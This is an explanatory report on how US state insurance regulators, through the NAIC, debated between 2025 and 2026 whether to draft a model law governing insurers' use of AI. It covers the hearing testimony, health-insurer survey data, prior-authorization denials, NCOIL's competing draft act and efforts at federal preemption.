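# The NAIC's deliberations on a model law for insurers' use of AI, 2025–2026

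## From the 2023 bulletin to the question of a binding law

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) is the standard-setting association of insurance regulators from the US states, the District of Columbia and the US territories. In December 2023 its members adopted a model bulletin on artificial intelligence, a template for state regulators to use in telling insurers how existing law applies to their AI systems. The bulletin created no new legal duties. In May 2025 the NAIC's Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group (the Working Group) asked insurers, consumer advocates and others whether the NAIC should follow it with a model law, which is a draft statute for state legislatures to enact. Before deciding, the Working Group turned to testing a questionnaire for examining insurers' use of AI.

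States do most insurance regulation in the US, so an insurer that sells in thirty states answers to thirty regulators under thirty insurance codes. The McCarran-Ferguson Act, a 1945 federal law, leaves the field to the states unless Congress passes a law that specifically addresses insurance. The NAIC cited the act in 2025 when it wrote to Congress to oppose a proposed moratorium on state AI rules, according to *NAIC Opposes Federal Moratorium on AI Regulation in Insurance Sector* (2025). Much of the NAIC's work is keeping state insurance codes reasonably alike. It cannot legislate, so the legal force of its publications depends on the kind of document and on what each state does with it.

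A principle states aims, and an insurer faces no penalty for ignoring it. A bulletin sets out how a regulator interprets existing laws and what practices the regulator expects to find. An insurer that departs from a bulletin breaks the law only if its conduct also violates one of the underlying statutes. Kathleen Birrane, then Maryland's insurance commissioner and chair of the committee responsible for the 2023 text, described that text as "an interpretive bulletin" that each state would consider for itself, as reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*. A model law has no force until a state legislature enacts it. It then binds insurers in that state, and the regulator can treat a breach as an offence in itself.

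### How the NAIC makes a model law

Since 2007 a proposed model law has had to meet two tests (NAIC, 2023). The subject must call for a minimum national standard or for uniformity among the states, and the NAIC must dedicate significant regulator and staff resources to supporting the law's adoption. A group whose topic fails these tests can instead write a guideline, which is a statement of best practice that a state may use as the basis for a law, regulation or bulletin.

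A working group needs approval from its parent committee and the NAIC's Executive Committee before it can start drafting a model law, unless federal law calls for the model. Each committee approves by simple majority, according to ThinkAdvisor's *NAIC Changes Model Law Policy* (2007). For an AI law, the parent would be the Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee (the H Committee). A request may have to forecast the law's progress. The request for an earlier law on corporate governance predicted that the committee would finish within a year and win the final vote, according to Wink's *NAIC Panel to Start Work on Corporate Governance Model Law*.

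Once the Executive Committee agrees, the drafters have one year plus one national meeting to finish, and they hold public meetings during that time. The draft then needs a two-thirds vote in the parent committee and another in the Executive Committee and Plenary, the NAIC's full membership. A commissioner who votes yes commits to devoting resources to implementing the law in their own jurisdiction.

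The NAIC aims for a majority of states to adopt a model law within three years, with as few changes as possible. Adoption can fall far short of that goal. In a March 2026 status report, the NAIC (2026) counted five jurisdictions that had adopted its 2021 amendments to a model regulation on annuity disclosure, and none that had acted on its 2024 amendments to one on accident and sickness insurance. Even if an AI model law passed every vote on schedule, it would probably take years to bind most insurers, and legislatures could rewrite it before enacting it.

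### The 2020 principles and the 2023 bulletin

The NAIC adopted its AI principles in August 2020. They cover fairness and ethical use, accountability, compliance with state laws and regulations, transparency, and systems that are safe, secure, fair and robust. They also call on insurers to take active steps against proxy discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral factor stands in for race or another protected trait. The 2023 bulletin does not address proxy discrimination, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Switching Sides*.

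The bulletin interprets five existing model laws, and each state replaces the references to them with citations to its own versions. The NAIC (2023) relied chiefly on the laws against unfair trade practices and unfair claims settlement practices. The other three deal with corporate governance disclosure, property and casualty rates, and market conduct examinations, which are reviews of how an insurer treats its customers. The bulletin's central proposition is that these laws apply whatever tool an insurer uses. A rate that would be unfairly discriminatory if an actuary had set it by hand is just as unlawful if a machine-learning model produces it.

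The regulators also expect every insurer to maintain a written programme for the responsible use of AI, which the bulletin calls an AIS Program. Senior managers who answer to the board should run it. The programme should cover every stage from product design to claims and fraud detection, and provide for telling affected consumers that AI is in use. The controls should match the risk to consumers, but the insurer itself assesses that risk, weighing factors such as the severity of possible harm and how far humans take part in the final decision.

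The guidance on testing is fairly detailed about methods. Insurers should validate their models and retest them as necessary, for instance by comparing performance during development with performance on data gathered after launch. They should also check for model drift, the decline in a model's performance when current conditions no longer resemble its training data. Regulators "encourage" tests for errors, bias and unfair discrimination, but they don't require a specific discrimination test, set a pass mark or give a timetable.

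Under the bulletin, an insurer should also investigate an outside company before using its data or models, and should seek contract terms, "where appropriate and available", that give the insurer audit rights and oblige the vendor to cooperate with regulators. That qualification matters for a small insurer with little bargaining power. The bulletin places no direct duty on the vendor.

The bulletin defines an "Adverse Consumer Outcome" as a decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates existing insurance standards, so a harmful but lawful decision falls outside the definition. It does not define unfair discrimination or bias, and it sets out no classes of risk. States may already define some of its terms differently, according to a drafting note. In 2026 Dorothy Andrews of the NAIC was still urging regulators to agree on shared definitions of AI, consumer harm and risk classes so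 that supervision would be comparable from state to state. The bulletin also allows insurers to show that they comply with the law through "alternative means", without following any of its practices.

By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to the NAIC's (2026) adoption map. The count excludes California, Colorado, New York and Texas, which the NAIC lists separately because they have their own insurance-specific rules or guidance. Colorado has a regulation, New York has a circular letter, and California and Texas have bulletins. The map lists nothing for the remaining 22 states, and it does not show whether an adopting state has also passed an AI statute. Adoption had nearly stopped, with only Hawaii joining after March 2025, in December of that year. Reports from mid-2025 that give the total as "24 states" count the District as a state.

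### An illustration: the faulty claims model

Suppose a home insurer buys a model from a vendor to estimate repair costs. The model was trained on old prices, so when building costs rise, its estimates are too low and the insurer underpays hundreds of claims. The insurer has no AIS Program, and nobody has checked the model since launch.

Under existing law, a state insurance department that receives complaints can open a market conduct action, demand the claim files and ask how the insurer arrived at its figures. If the insurer's handling of claims violated the state's claims settlement law, the department can enforce that law even if software produced the numbers. But the case depends on what happened to the claimants, so in practice it is likely to start after they have lost money.

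In a state that has adopted the bulletin, insurers have notice of what the department will ask for: the written AIS Program, an inventory of models, the results of validation and drift testing, vendor contracts and the checks made before signing them. The bulletin gives the regulator a list of requests and a benchmark for judging an insurer's controls, but no new power, and lacking an AIS Program is not itself an offence. In the spring of 2025, Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* found no sign yet of significant enforcement in the adopting states.

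A statute could make it a violation for an insurer to lack an AIS Program. The regulator could then act before any claimant was underpaid, without having to prove that the model was faulty. A legislature could also require drift tests at fixed intervals, give claimants a right to an explanation or to human review, or let the regulator pursue the vendor directly. A law that only required the AIS Program would let the regulator act earlier but give it no new power over vendors.

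### The three pillars

The Working Group took up this ground on 25 March 2025, at the NAIC's spring meeting. Its chair, the Pennsylvania commissioner Michael Humphreys, and the Iowa commissioner Doug Ommen outlined a plan in four steps: define principles and survey insurers' use of AI, develop tools for evaluating risk, settle regulatory oversight and accountability, and look for remaining gaps. They described themselves as about halfway through. The ideas for a possible law belonged to the oversight step and came under three headings, governance, transparency and accountability, which the group later called its three pillars. (The law firm Carlton Fields uses "pillars" for the four steps instead, which can confuse a reader who compares accounts.)

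The details were still unsettled. Carlton Fields' *NAIC Big Data Working Group Continues Building a Regulatory Structure* describes guidance on when a human must take part in a decision and when an insurer may not rely on AI alone. It also lists disclosures about the use of AI, the use of data, the reasons for decisions, and adverse consumer outcomes. The firm does not sort these items under the three headings. Human involvement fits most naturally under governance and the disclosures under transparency, though reporting adverse outcomes could also serve accountability. The ideas already went further than the bulletin, which treats human involvement as one factor in an insurer's own risk assessment and does not identify any decisions that AI may not make alone.

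Peter Kochenburger, a visiting law professor at Southern University Law Center, told the group that since 2020 consumers had not gained "a single, specific right or guideline", as Hilton reported in *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules* (2025). Humphreys answered that consumers have rights under existing law but agreed that "we must go faster". He said that state legislatures were producing widely differing AI bills and that regulators who wanted Congress to stay out of insurance "had better start doing something". He also presented a survey of 93 health insurers in which 92% said they were using, planning to use or exploring AI. Brian Bayerle, chief actuary of the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, wanted the group to assess how well the bulletin was working before it considered further requirements, but Humphreys did not accept that regulators had to wait.

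### The request for information

Seven weeks later the group put the matter to the public. In the NAIC's *AI Request for Information* (2025), or RFI, it described the bulletin as an important first step "but not the last step", and asked ten questions. Eight concerned a model law:

1. How do stakeholders react in general to the possibility of a model law discussion?
2. Are there goals to consider beyond writing regulators' expectations into law consistently across the states?
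3. As AI keeps changing, do existing laws protect consumers well enough from unfair discrimination and unethical practices?
4. What do stakeholders think of the three pillars and the specifics under each?
5. Should the discussion take in all lines of insurance together, or go line by line?
6. Should requirements vary with the size of the company, and if so, how?
7. Should an AI model law include third-party vendors, or should they have a separate one?
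8. Which states' legislation should guide the group?

The other two concerned a planned examination tool, which regulators would use in examinations and insurers could use to assess themselves:

9. Which industry templates should regulators consult in designing the questionnaire?
10. Could they adapt any templates from outside insurance?

The case for a statute depends mostly on Question 3, since a regulator who thinks existing law already covers the faulty claims model has less reason to want a new law. Questions 2 and 5 relate to one of the NAIC's two tests, whether a subject needs uniformity. The group asked nothing about the other test, the commitment of resources.

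Accounts of the RFI's timetable conflict, partly because two versions of the document are online. Both are dated 12 May 2025 and contain the same questions, but one allows 25 days for comment, ending on 9 June, and the other allows 45 days, ending on 30 June. The guaranty associations' organisation NOLHGA (2025), in its newsletter of 23 May, and Carlton Fields' *Working in Two Mediums, NAIC Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* both gave 15 May as the date of issue and 9 June as the deadline. Adair, Byrne and Couger's *Update on NAIC’s Consideration of AI Model Law for Insurers* (2025), a client alert of 22 May from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, gave 12 May and 30 June.

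NOLHGA's newsletter of 30 May clears up the deadline by reporting that the Working Group had extended the comment period to 30 June. The alert suggests that it had done so by 22 May. NOLHGA and Carlton Fields both give 15 May as the date of issue, which is more likely than the alert's date because 25 days from 15 May is 9 June. The group most likely released the document on 15 May under the date of 12 May, then within about a week posted a second version with a later deadline and the same date at the top. The Working Group received 33 comment letters.

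## What insurers, consumer groups, providers and regulators told the NAIC

The 33 letters came from state insurance departments, consumer representatives, health care providers, trade associations, technology companies, consultants and an advisory organisation, according to the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2025). Humphreys gave the Working Group a preliminary summary on 16 July, which appears in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025). Some writers wanted a model law and stressed uniformity, consumer protection and outside vendors, while others wanted more states to adopt the bulletin and any further guidance to be issued as a bulletin too. He gave no count for either side.

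On 12 August the group heard the arguments in person in Minneapolis. The hearing's minutes, also titled *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025), list three state insurance departments and 14 outside groups as speakers. All seven industry trade associations opposed starting on a model law at that point, while the patient and provider groups asked for binding rules.

### Whether existing law is enough

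The trade associations started from the bulletin's premise that insurance law governs what an insurer does, whatever tool it uses. Lindsey Klarkowski of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies compared AI to a calculator or a spreadsheet. She said that NAIC model laws already cover the activities in which insurers use AI, and that most states have adopted those laws in similar form. Sarah Wood of the Insured Retirement Institute also thought existing law was a strong foundation, and wanted to see whether regulators found gaps as they put the bulletin into practice.

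Matt Vece of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association said that a policyholder harmed by an AI-related decision can complain to the regulator or take legal action, and that the regulator can impose penalties up to revoking the insurer's licence. Scott Harrison of the American InsurTech Council, which represents insurance technology companies, cited an example from outside insurance. The US Department of Justice had just settled a price-fixing case involving AI tools with a large property manager, using only existing antitrust laws.

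The industry made the same argument when the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state legislators, took up its own AI model law later in 2025. In the *Joint Industry Letter on NCOIL AI Model Law* (2025), trade associations cited "robust existing technology-neutral law". In opposing the model law, they also quoted NCOIL's own comment to the NAIC that AI was "evolving so rapidly" that legislation might struggle to keep up. The InsurTech Council told the legislators that insurance law should "regulate outcomes, not technologies" (AITC, 2025). The worry about pace seems strongest against a statute that names particular techniques. It has less force against one that requires a governance programme or gives customers a right to an explanation, since neither depends on how a model works.

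Supporters of a model law complained at the hearing that existing statutes leave gaps, though they did not dispute that those statutes apply to AI. Lucy Culp of the Leukemia & Lymphoma Society, a patient organisation, wanted a minimum regulatory standard in every state. Culp was also concerned that insurers who govern themselves test for bias differently, so an AI model might pass at one company and fail at another.

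Kochenburger, the law professor who had pressed the group in March, asked for a fourth pillar on consumer rights, arguing that consumers should know what data an insurer uses about them, including social media and shopping data, and be able to correct mistakes. This is a fair reply to Vece's list of remedies, because most of them work only if the customer knows that something has gone wrong. A person whose file contains a false entry from a data broker may see only a higher premium or a refusal.

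The NAIC survey of health insurers, which 16 states ran and Humphreys had presented in March, gives that point some support. It asked about data not covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that lets people see and dispute their credit reports. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports that, for most of their operations, only 36% of insurers said they told consumers what such data they collected and how they used it, and 44% said consumers could correct it. So most health insurers were not offering these rights voluntarily. The figures don't show how often the data were wrong or whether anyone was harmed.

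The American College of Rheumatology argued in its letter that laws such as the Civil Rights Act prohibit overt discrimination but are less suited to catching a model that relies on ZIP codes or occupations that correlate with a protected trait, according to The Rheumatologist's *ACR Urges Strong AI Safeguards in State Model Legislation*. Bayerle of the life insurers' council came closest to answering this at the hearing, pointing out that the bulletin already applies the laws on discrimination and unfair trade practices to AI. That leaves the college's concern largely unanswered, because the bulletin does not define unfair discrimination and an insurer could reasonably say that it does not know whether a given correlation is unlawful.

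### Whether it is too early

Industry speakers in Minneapolis often called a model law "premature", and two state insurance departments largely agreed. Christian Citarella, speaking for New Hampshire, said the commissioner, D.J. Bettencourt, and the department's staff recommended that regulators "wait and see". They believed that state law already gave them enough authority over insurers' AI, and they thought regulators still understood too little about AI to draft language broad enough to work. They wanted the states that had issued the bulletin to compare how insurers responded to an examination or investigation, and to consider legislation if that exposed gaps in authority.

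Virginia's objection was more about resources. Dan Bumpus of the state's Bureau of Insurance said the group should spend its limited time helping more states adopt the bulletin, training staff, and developing the questionnaire for examining insurers' AI. Experience with the questionnaire would then show what a future model law needed to address.

Jason Lapham of the Colorado Division of Insurance, whose state already had its own AI regulation for insurers, wanted the model law discussion to continue. Lapham named data usage, governance, risk management and "quantitatively testing outcomes" as subjects. Outcome testing would go well beyond the bulletin. A governance review covers whether an insurer has a procedure for catching bias, but an insurer with an excellent procedure on paper can still fail an outcome test, which compares the model's actual decisions across groups. Such a test could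 check, for example, whether a claims model refuses similar claims from Black and white policyholders at different rates.

Humphreys reported that of the 84 health insurers that answered the survey's questions on testing, 63 said they already tested algorithmic outcomes for bias and 21 said they did not. Their measures included demographic parity, which compares how often each group receives a favourable result, and equalized odds, which compares a model's error rates between groups. These measures can conflict. If two groups differ in how many of their claims are valid, a model that makes no errors satisfies equalized odds but approves the groups at different rates, and so fails demographic parity. A law that required outcome testing would have to specify a measure or let insurers choose one.

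Insurers often lack data on race, too. The method they cited most often for filling the gap estimates a person's race from first name, surname and address, which introduces errors. New Hampshire's doubts about drafting look reasonable here, but the lack of an agreed test is also a problem for companies trying to comply now. Jane Tran of Sixfold, which sells AI software for underwriting, told the H Committee the day after the hearing that the bulletin encourages bias testing without detailed guidance on what regulators expect. Tran thought more discussion with the industry would help, according to the NAIC.

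At a later meeting, Kochenburger responded that the argument that a law is premature "could be made on any work on AI indefinitely", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*. The objection had some merit, because neither New Hampshire nor Virginia had said how many examinations would be enough, or by when. New Hampshire had at least said it would change its mind if regulators turned out to lack authority. But an examination could show that regulators had enough authority to obtain every document from an insurer, while the insurer's customers still had no right to learn what data it held on them.

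### Denials of health coverage

The most concrete complaints at the hearing concerned health insurance, and especially prior authorization, in which an insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Noah Isserman of the American Hospital Association said that AI had been the sole decision-maker in some of these cases and had harmed patients. The association proposed six guardrails:

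- Insurers explain in plain language where AI enters their decisions, what data trained it and what results it produces.
- AI systems follow widely accepted clinical criteria.
- A patient's circumstances and care team's recommendations take precedence over the algorithm.
- A patient whose denial involved AI receives a plain explanation of its role.
- A qualified clinician reviews any recommendation to deny, and documents a review of the patient's record.
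- Insurers test for bias that limits any group's access to care.

Isserman also asked for testing after a system goes into use. Michael Francisco of the Association for Clinical Oncology wanted legislation to require human review of denials and ban unvalidated tools. Shanna Howe of the Emergency Department Practice Management Association said insurers approve and deny the same clinical scenario without explanation, which makes an appeal nearly impossible to write. Howe wanted a model law to include penalties and a power to inspect an insurer's AI at any time, which Texas already allowed under Senate Bill 815.

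Humphreys asked whether the emergency group's members knew that insurers were using AI. Howe said they did not know at the time of service and found out only after the insurer had processed the claim and responded. Robert Carey, Maine's insurance superintendent, wondered whether patients needed to know about AI that only sped up an approval. Culp thought disclosure mattered for denials but probably not for approvals.

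Culp said that about 68% of health insurers were using or planning to use AI to review prior authorization requests. The figure comes from DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues' full report on the NAIC survey, *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, and is narrower than it sounds. It represents 52 of the 76 insurers that sold individual major medical policies, including some that were only exploring the idea, and covers only the review of requests for approval. Only 29 of the 52 had such a system in production. When asked separately about reviewing requests for denial, nine insurers (12%) answered yes, four of them with a system in production.

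The pattern was similar in the other kinds of health plan, as the survey's counts of insurers using, planning or exploring AI show:

| Type of plan | Insurers selling it | AI to review for approval | AI to review for denial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Individual | 76 | 52 | 9 |
| Small group | 67 | 47 | 7 |
| Large group | 66 | 45 | 5 |
| Student | 18 | 14 | 2 |

These numbers suggest that using AI to recommend denials was uncommon in early 2025, but they probably understate AI's influence on denials. Several insurers told DeFrain and colleagues that they used AI to pull relevant passages from medical records for a clinician to read. If the software misses a passage, the clinician may deny the request in good faith, and the insurer could still truthfully report that it does not use AI to deny care. The question about denials also did not cover whether a clinician confirmed the result, so the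 answers don't show whether AI had decided cases alone, as Isserman claimed.

Francisco cited reports that algorithms had denied hundreds of thousands of claims, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. This almost certainly refers to an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum into the insurer Cigna. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted for the procedure, and doctors then signed off on denying the mismatches in groups. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign off on fifty claims.

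PxDx reviewed bills after treatment, so the case did not involve prior authorization. Cigna said PxDx covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and paid 94% of the claims automatically. The company also said it was not AI, calling it "simple sorting technology" that used no algorithms or machine learning. ProPublica described the matching software as an algorithm, but nothing in its account suggests that the software learned from data.

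The 1.2 seconds is therefore how long doctors took. Requiring human review alone would not have prevented these denials, because a doctor had signed every one. The hospital association's version, which requires the clinician to document a review of the patient's record, might have. The case also supports the trade associations' position. A statute limited to machine learning could miss PxDx, whereas Maryland's insurance regulators told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with the state's existing law. But Cigna had used the system for more than a decade before reporters exposed it, which suggests that existing enforcement was weak.

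Humphreys asked the two health insurance associations to confirm that their members supported having a human involved before any adverse prior authorization decision. Randi Chapman of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association said they did. Under a recent industry commitment, medical professionals would continue to review requests that had not been recommended for approval on clinical grounds, and Chapman said this standard was already in effect.

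Carey then asked about denials for other reasons, such as a finding that the policy doesn't cover the service. According to the NAIC, Chapman believed that AI was used for clinical denials but wanted to check, so the question remained open. Bob Ridgeway of AHIP, the other health insurance association, replied in general terms that AI mostly made approvals faster. Chapman's assurance extended only to refusals of care judged medically unnecessary, but a patient also goes without an operation if the plan classes it as cosmetic and therefore excluded.

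### Small insurers, different lines and vendors

On the RFI's question about company size, the provider groups opposed weaker protection for customers of small insurers. Francisco wanted rules to depend on the system's risk, not the company's size. The rheumatologists proposed a compromise in which every patient has the same protection but small insurers get more time or simpler reporting. Bayerle, for the life insurers, answered that the bulletin's risk-based approach already suited companies of different sizes and lines of business.

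Katie Dzurec of the American Academy of Actuaries, the profession's US body, said that broad, principles-based standards should apply to all insurance products and markets, to insurers of every size, and equally to third-party vendors. The Academy also wanted consistent definitions of key terms, and its one condition was that any model language fit sound risk management. Dzurec did not say whether the NAIC should start drafting. The Academy's vice presidents for casualty, health, life, and risk management and financial reporting sent the letter, *Academy Comments to NAIC on Proposed AI in Insurance Model Law* (2025).

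In their later letter to NCOIL, the trade associations warned against a "one-size-fits-all approach" that ignored differences between lines of insurance. The concerns raised at the hearing did differ by line. The hospitals wanted a clinician to read the file, which has no obvious counterpart in home insurance. Lauren Cavanaugh of the consulting firm Risk and Regulatory Consulting suggested that insurers who assess a house from aerial images should tell the owner what the images reveal, so the owner can prevent a loss. Broad principles like the Academy's could cover both situations, though each line would probably still need its own detailed rules.

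Several groups wanted more accountability for vendors' models but differed on who should be accountable. Culp and Kochenburger wanted the insurer to answer for the results of any model it uses, whoever built it. The hospital association and the rheumatologists wanted the rules to bind vendors as well, and the rheumatologists warned that leaving vendors out would create loopholes. If only the insurer is liable, a regulator has one company to pursue, but that company may be unable to explain the model it bought.

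The evidence on regulators' access to vendor information is mixed. Humphreys reported that 85% of insurers in the health survey said their vendor contracts placed no limits on disclosure to regulators. But Lapham, describing the work of a separate NAIC group on third-party data and models, told the H Committee that regulators often struggle to get information that the insurer does not have. These accounts can both be true, because a contract that permits disclosure is of little use when the vendor has never told the insurer what is in the model.

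### Facts in dispute and the burden of proof

Regulators could settle some of these disputes by gathering evidence. They could ask health insurers whether a person reviews non-clinical denials, the question Chapman could not answer, and sample files to see how long the reviews take. They could also request a vendor's documentation during an examination and record whether they receive it. The existing survey can't settle these disputes, partly because the 16 states agreed not to use its data to judge whether any company was complying with the law.

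The other dispute is over what must be shown before drafting begins, and by whom. Chapman wanted a comprehensive review of current laws to identify a clear policy gap first, since a model law might otherwise duplicate or contradict them. Harrison suggested starting with the laws cited in the bulletin. Such a review is sensible and takes fairly little work compared with drafting a statute. But it puts the burden of proof on consumers and providers, who often can't tell that an insurer has used AI, while insurers hold most of the evidence. Kochenburger would have reversed that burden, treating the lack of specific consumer rights as reason enough to proceed.

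Better facts would narrow that disagreement but not end it. If every insurer admitted that it kept shopping data on its customers and never let them see it, Kochenburger would call that a gap, and a trade association could still ask which customer had suffered a harm that existing law could not remedy. Humphreys did not choose between the two positions. He said at the end of the hearing that the Working Group would regroup in the fall to discuss next steps, and the following day he reminded the H Committee that he had never said the group would develop a model law.

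## The regulators divide and put off a decision

On 13 August 2025, Humphreys reminded the H Committee that he had not said the Working Group would develop a model law. He described the RFI as the natural next step after the principles, the bulletin and the surveys of companies (NAIC, 2025). Regulators reviewed the written comments in a closed session on 9 September. On 29 September, the Working Group held a public online meeting to discuss whether to go ahead.

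### The meeting of 29 September 2025

Humphreys framed the choice as pursuing a model law or waiting for feedback from a pilot of the evaluation tool, the questionnaire for examining insurers' AI. The minutes list other options (NAIC, 2025). A law could require only that insurers explain which AI systems and data they use and how, or it could cover only health insurance. The group could also drop the idea of a law and encourage more states to adopt the bulletin, as some of the comment letters had suggested.

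Under a disclosure law, the homeowners affected by the faulty claims model would have learned that software had estimated their repairs, but nobody would have had to check the software. A health-only law would not have covered them.

Michael Conway, Colorado's insurance commissioner, argued hardest for moving forward on a model law or regulation. He called it "vitally important," InsuranceNewsNet reported, because otherwise "other regulatory bodies within our states and at the federal level" would step in. He thought disclosures were a logical first step but wanted the group to go further.

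Ommen, the Iowa commissioner, thought a model law might be premature, but added, "I don't mean premature in that legal action isn't needed." The bulletin and the evaluation tool would show regulators what insurers were doing, and he wanted that information before deciding. He disagreed with Conway mainly about timing. His position also differed from that of the trade associations, which saw no need for a new law.

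Mary Block of Vermont and Colton Schulz of North Dakota don't fit neatly into either camp. Block said Vermont had been considering disclosures to policyholders about the data in AI systems. A general statute already allowed Vermont's commissioner to write disclosure regulations without a model law, but Block said having one to refer to would make the job easier. Schulz wanted an analysis of what a model law could supply that the bulletin lacked, and noted that regulators were interested in standard disclosure templates. The NAIC could meet much of this demand without a statute, for instance by publishing a template as a guideline.

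Kochenburger replied that one could call any work on AI premature indefinitely, a point that applied most directly to Ommen. Kochenburger urged the group not to wait for more information, "which could take years and will always be a need". He was content to begin with transparency, since consumers had only what the Fair Credit Reporting Act provided, and that 1970s law covers little of the data insurers now use in underwriting. Ommen had a partial answer, because he had named a specific source of information, a tool the NAIC was already building. But he did not say what finding from the tool would persuade him that a law was needed.

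Humphreys then asked Miguel Romero of the NAIC's staff to poll members on what disclosures could look like and how they might lead to further tools or guidance in 2026. This internal survey on transparency was the only next step the group agreed on for the model law. The minutes contain no vote on drafting one.

### The survey and the 2026 charges

The NAIC seems not to have published any results from the survey. On 19 November Kochenburger asked what had become of the model law, which was missing from the plans for the December meeting. Humphreys replied that regulators had made no decisions, and mentioned a desire to poll members on disclosure and transparency (NAIC, 2025). The group had settled on a survey seven weeks earlier, but its chair was still describing it as a future task. The minutes of the December meeting give no results, and neither does the Working Group's August 2026 report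 to the H Committee (NAIC, 2026). Regulators may hold answers that they never released.

At the same November meeting Humphreys said the pilot could help identify regulatory gaps and inform the discussion of a possible model law. In December Ommen told the H Committee that once the pilot ended and the group had revised the tool, it "may revisit its discussion on next steps".

The NAIC's plans for 2026 point the same way. Each year it gives its committees and working groups "charges", which are formal assignments of work. The H Committee approved the 2026 charges by an electronic vote that ended on 19 November 2025, according to its December minutes, or on 17 November, according to the minutes of the vote itself. The Working Group received four:

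- research the use of big data and AI in insurance
- monitor state, federal and international activity on AI, respond where appropriate, and support adoption of the bulletin
- facilitate discussion of how to evaluate AI systems, and develop tools and training for regulators
- coordinate educational material for regulators.

None of them mentions a model law. The committee's own charges include "drafting and revising model laws" among the ways it may develop guidance, so the subject was within its remit. But the NAIC can be explicit when it wants a draft, as it was when it charged a separate privacy group with writing a new or revised model act. NOLHGA (2025) reported that the proposed changes to the Working Group's charges included support for the bulletin, which is close to what Virginia had recommended in August. The omission is only modest evidence of intent, because a group needs separate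 permission to draft a model law.

The Working Group spent most of its March 2026 meeting discussing how to implement the bulletin and hearing a panel on AI governance, according to Mayer Brown (2026). By August, Wisconsin's commissioner, Nathan Houdek, was chairing the group. Its meeting that month consisted of an update on the pilot and a presentation from the rating agency AM Best, according to the NAIC (2026).

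A separate NAIC group on third-party data and models had meanwhile taken up the subject of vendors, which the RFI also covered. Its draft framework of December 2025 would have required vendors to register with state insurance departments if insurers used their data or models in ways that directly affected consumers. The draft covered claims as well as pricing, in property and casualty, health and life insurance. By August 2026 the group was taking comments on a framework limited to pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance. The vendor of the faulty claims model would have had to register under the first version but apparently not under the second.

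### NCOIL's draft act

Conway had warned that others would act if the NAIC did not, and the state legislators in NCOIL were already trying. New York assembly member Erik Dilan and Oklahoma representative Forrest Bennett sponsored NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Insurers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dated 17 June. It was based on two Florida bills that had failed that year.

The draft covered claims in all lines of insurance. AI could not be the sole basis for denying or adjusting a claim, and only a "qualified human professional" could decide on a denial. Taylor Walker of the NAIC told the Working Group that this person would first have to do three things independently:

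1. Analyse the facts of the claim and the terms of the policy.
2. Check the AI system's output for accuracy.
3. Review any earlier decisions that people had made on the claim.

The insurer would have to keep detailed records of these reviews, describe its use of AI in its claims manual and give claimants a contact for more information. A doctor spending 1.2 seconds on each denial, as at Cigna, could hardly have completed those steps. The duty to check output also covered algorithms, so an insurer might not have escaped it by calling its software simple sorting.

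The draft had weaknesses even for those who shared its aims. It defined a "qualified" professional as someone with authority under the insurance code to deny the claim. That could mean a claims adjuster, but the hospital association wanted a clinician. The draft also required denial notices to state that AI was not the sole basis for the decision. Since it forbade using AI as the sole basis, every lawful notice would include this statement, and claimants could not tell from it whether AI had played any part.

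The American Medical Association supported the draft, arguing that health insurers had used AI to deny coverage with little or no human oversight. Four insurance trade associations opposed it. In their letter of 16 July, ACLI, AHIP, APCIA and NAMIC (2025) asked the legislators to consider what risks existing law failed to address in each line of insurance before taking any official action. They also asked whether NCOIL should regulate harmful outcomes instead of the use of AI.

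NCOIL's warning to the NAIC about the pace of AI was dated 30 June, 13 days after its own draft act, and the associations quoted the warning back to NCOIL. The timing is awkward, though the concern about pace applies less to a duty of human review than to most other rules.

In October, the American InsurTech Council (2025) sent the legislators a substitute act that would require every insurer to maintain a written programme for AI systems, with risk management, internal controls and documentation. An officer would certify compliance to the state insurance department each year, and the department could investigate and impose penalties. The council argued that NCOIL's version would add a separate AI standard to existing laws on claims and unfair discrimination, leaving insurers unsure which applied.

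The act essentially turned the bulletin's AIS Program into law, but it did not require human review, set a timetable for testing or give customers a right to an explanation.

Three weeks after the council made its offer, David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association told the Working Group that industry representatives were united in seeing no need for a model law. The offer also complicates that claim, because it showed that at least one industry group could accept a binding governance requirement. But the council may not otherwise have wanted a statute, since it was proposing its act as an alternative to one it liked less.

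NCOIL had not finalized its act by 12 December 2025 (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). There is no sign that it adopted the act in 2026. The responsible committee heard presentations that year on insurers' use of AI and on a federal executive order about state AI laws (NCOIL, 2026). In April it adopted NCOIL's *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026), which Dilan also sponsored. The resolution defends the states' authority over insurers' AI but is not a model act. It is unclear whether NCOIL has abandoned the draft act or only paused it.

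### Federal attempts to override state rules

The legislators had reason to worry that Congress would override state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a version of H.R.1, a large budget bill, that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Humphreys told the September meeting that state insurance regulators had played a strong part in persuading Congress to drop it.

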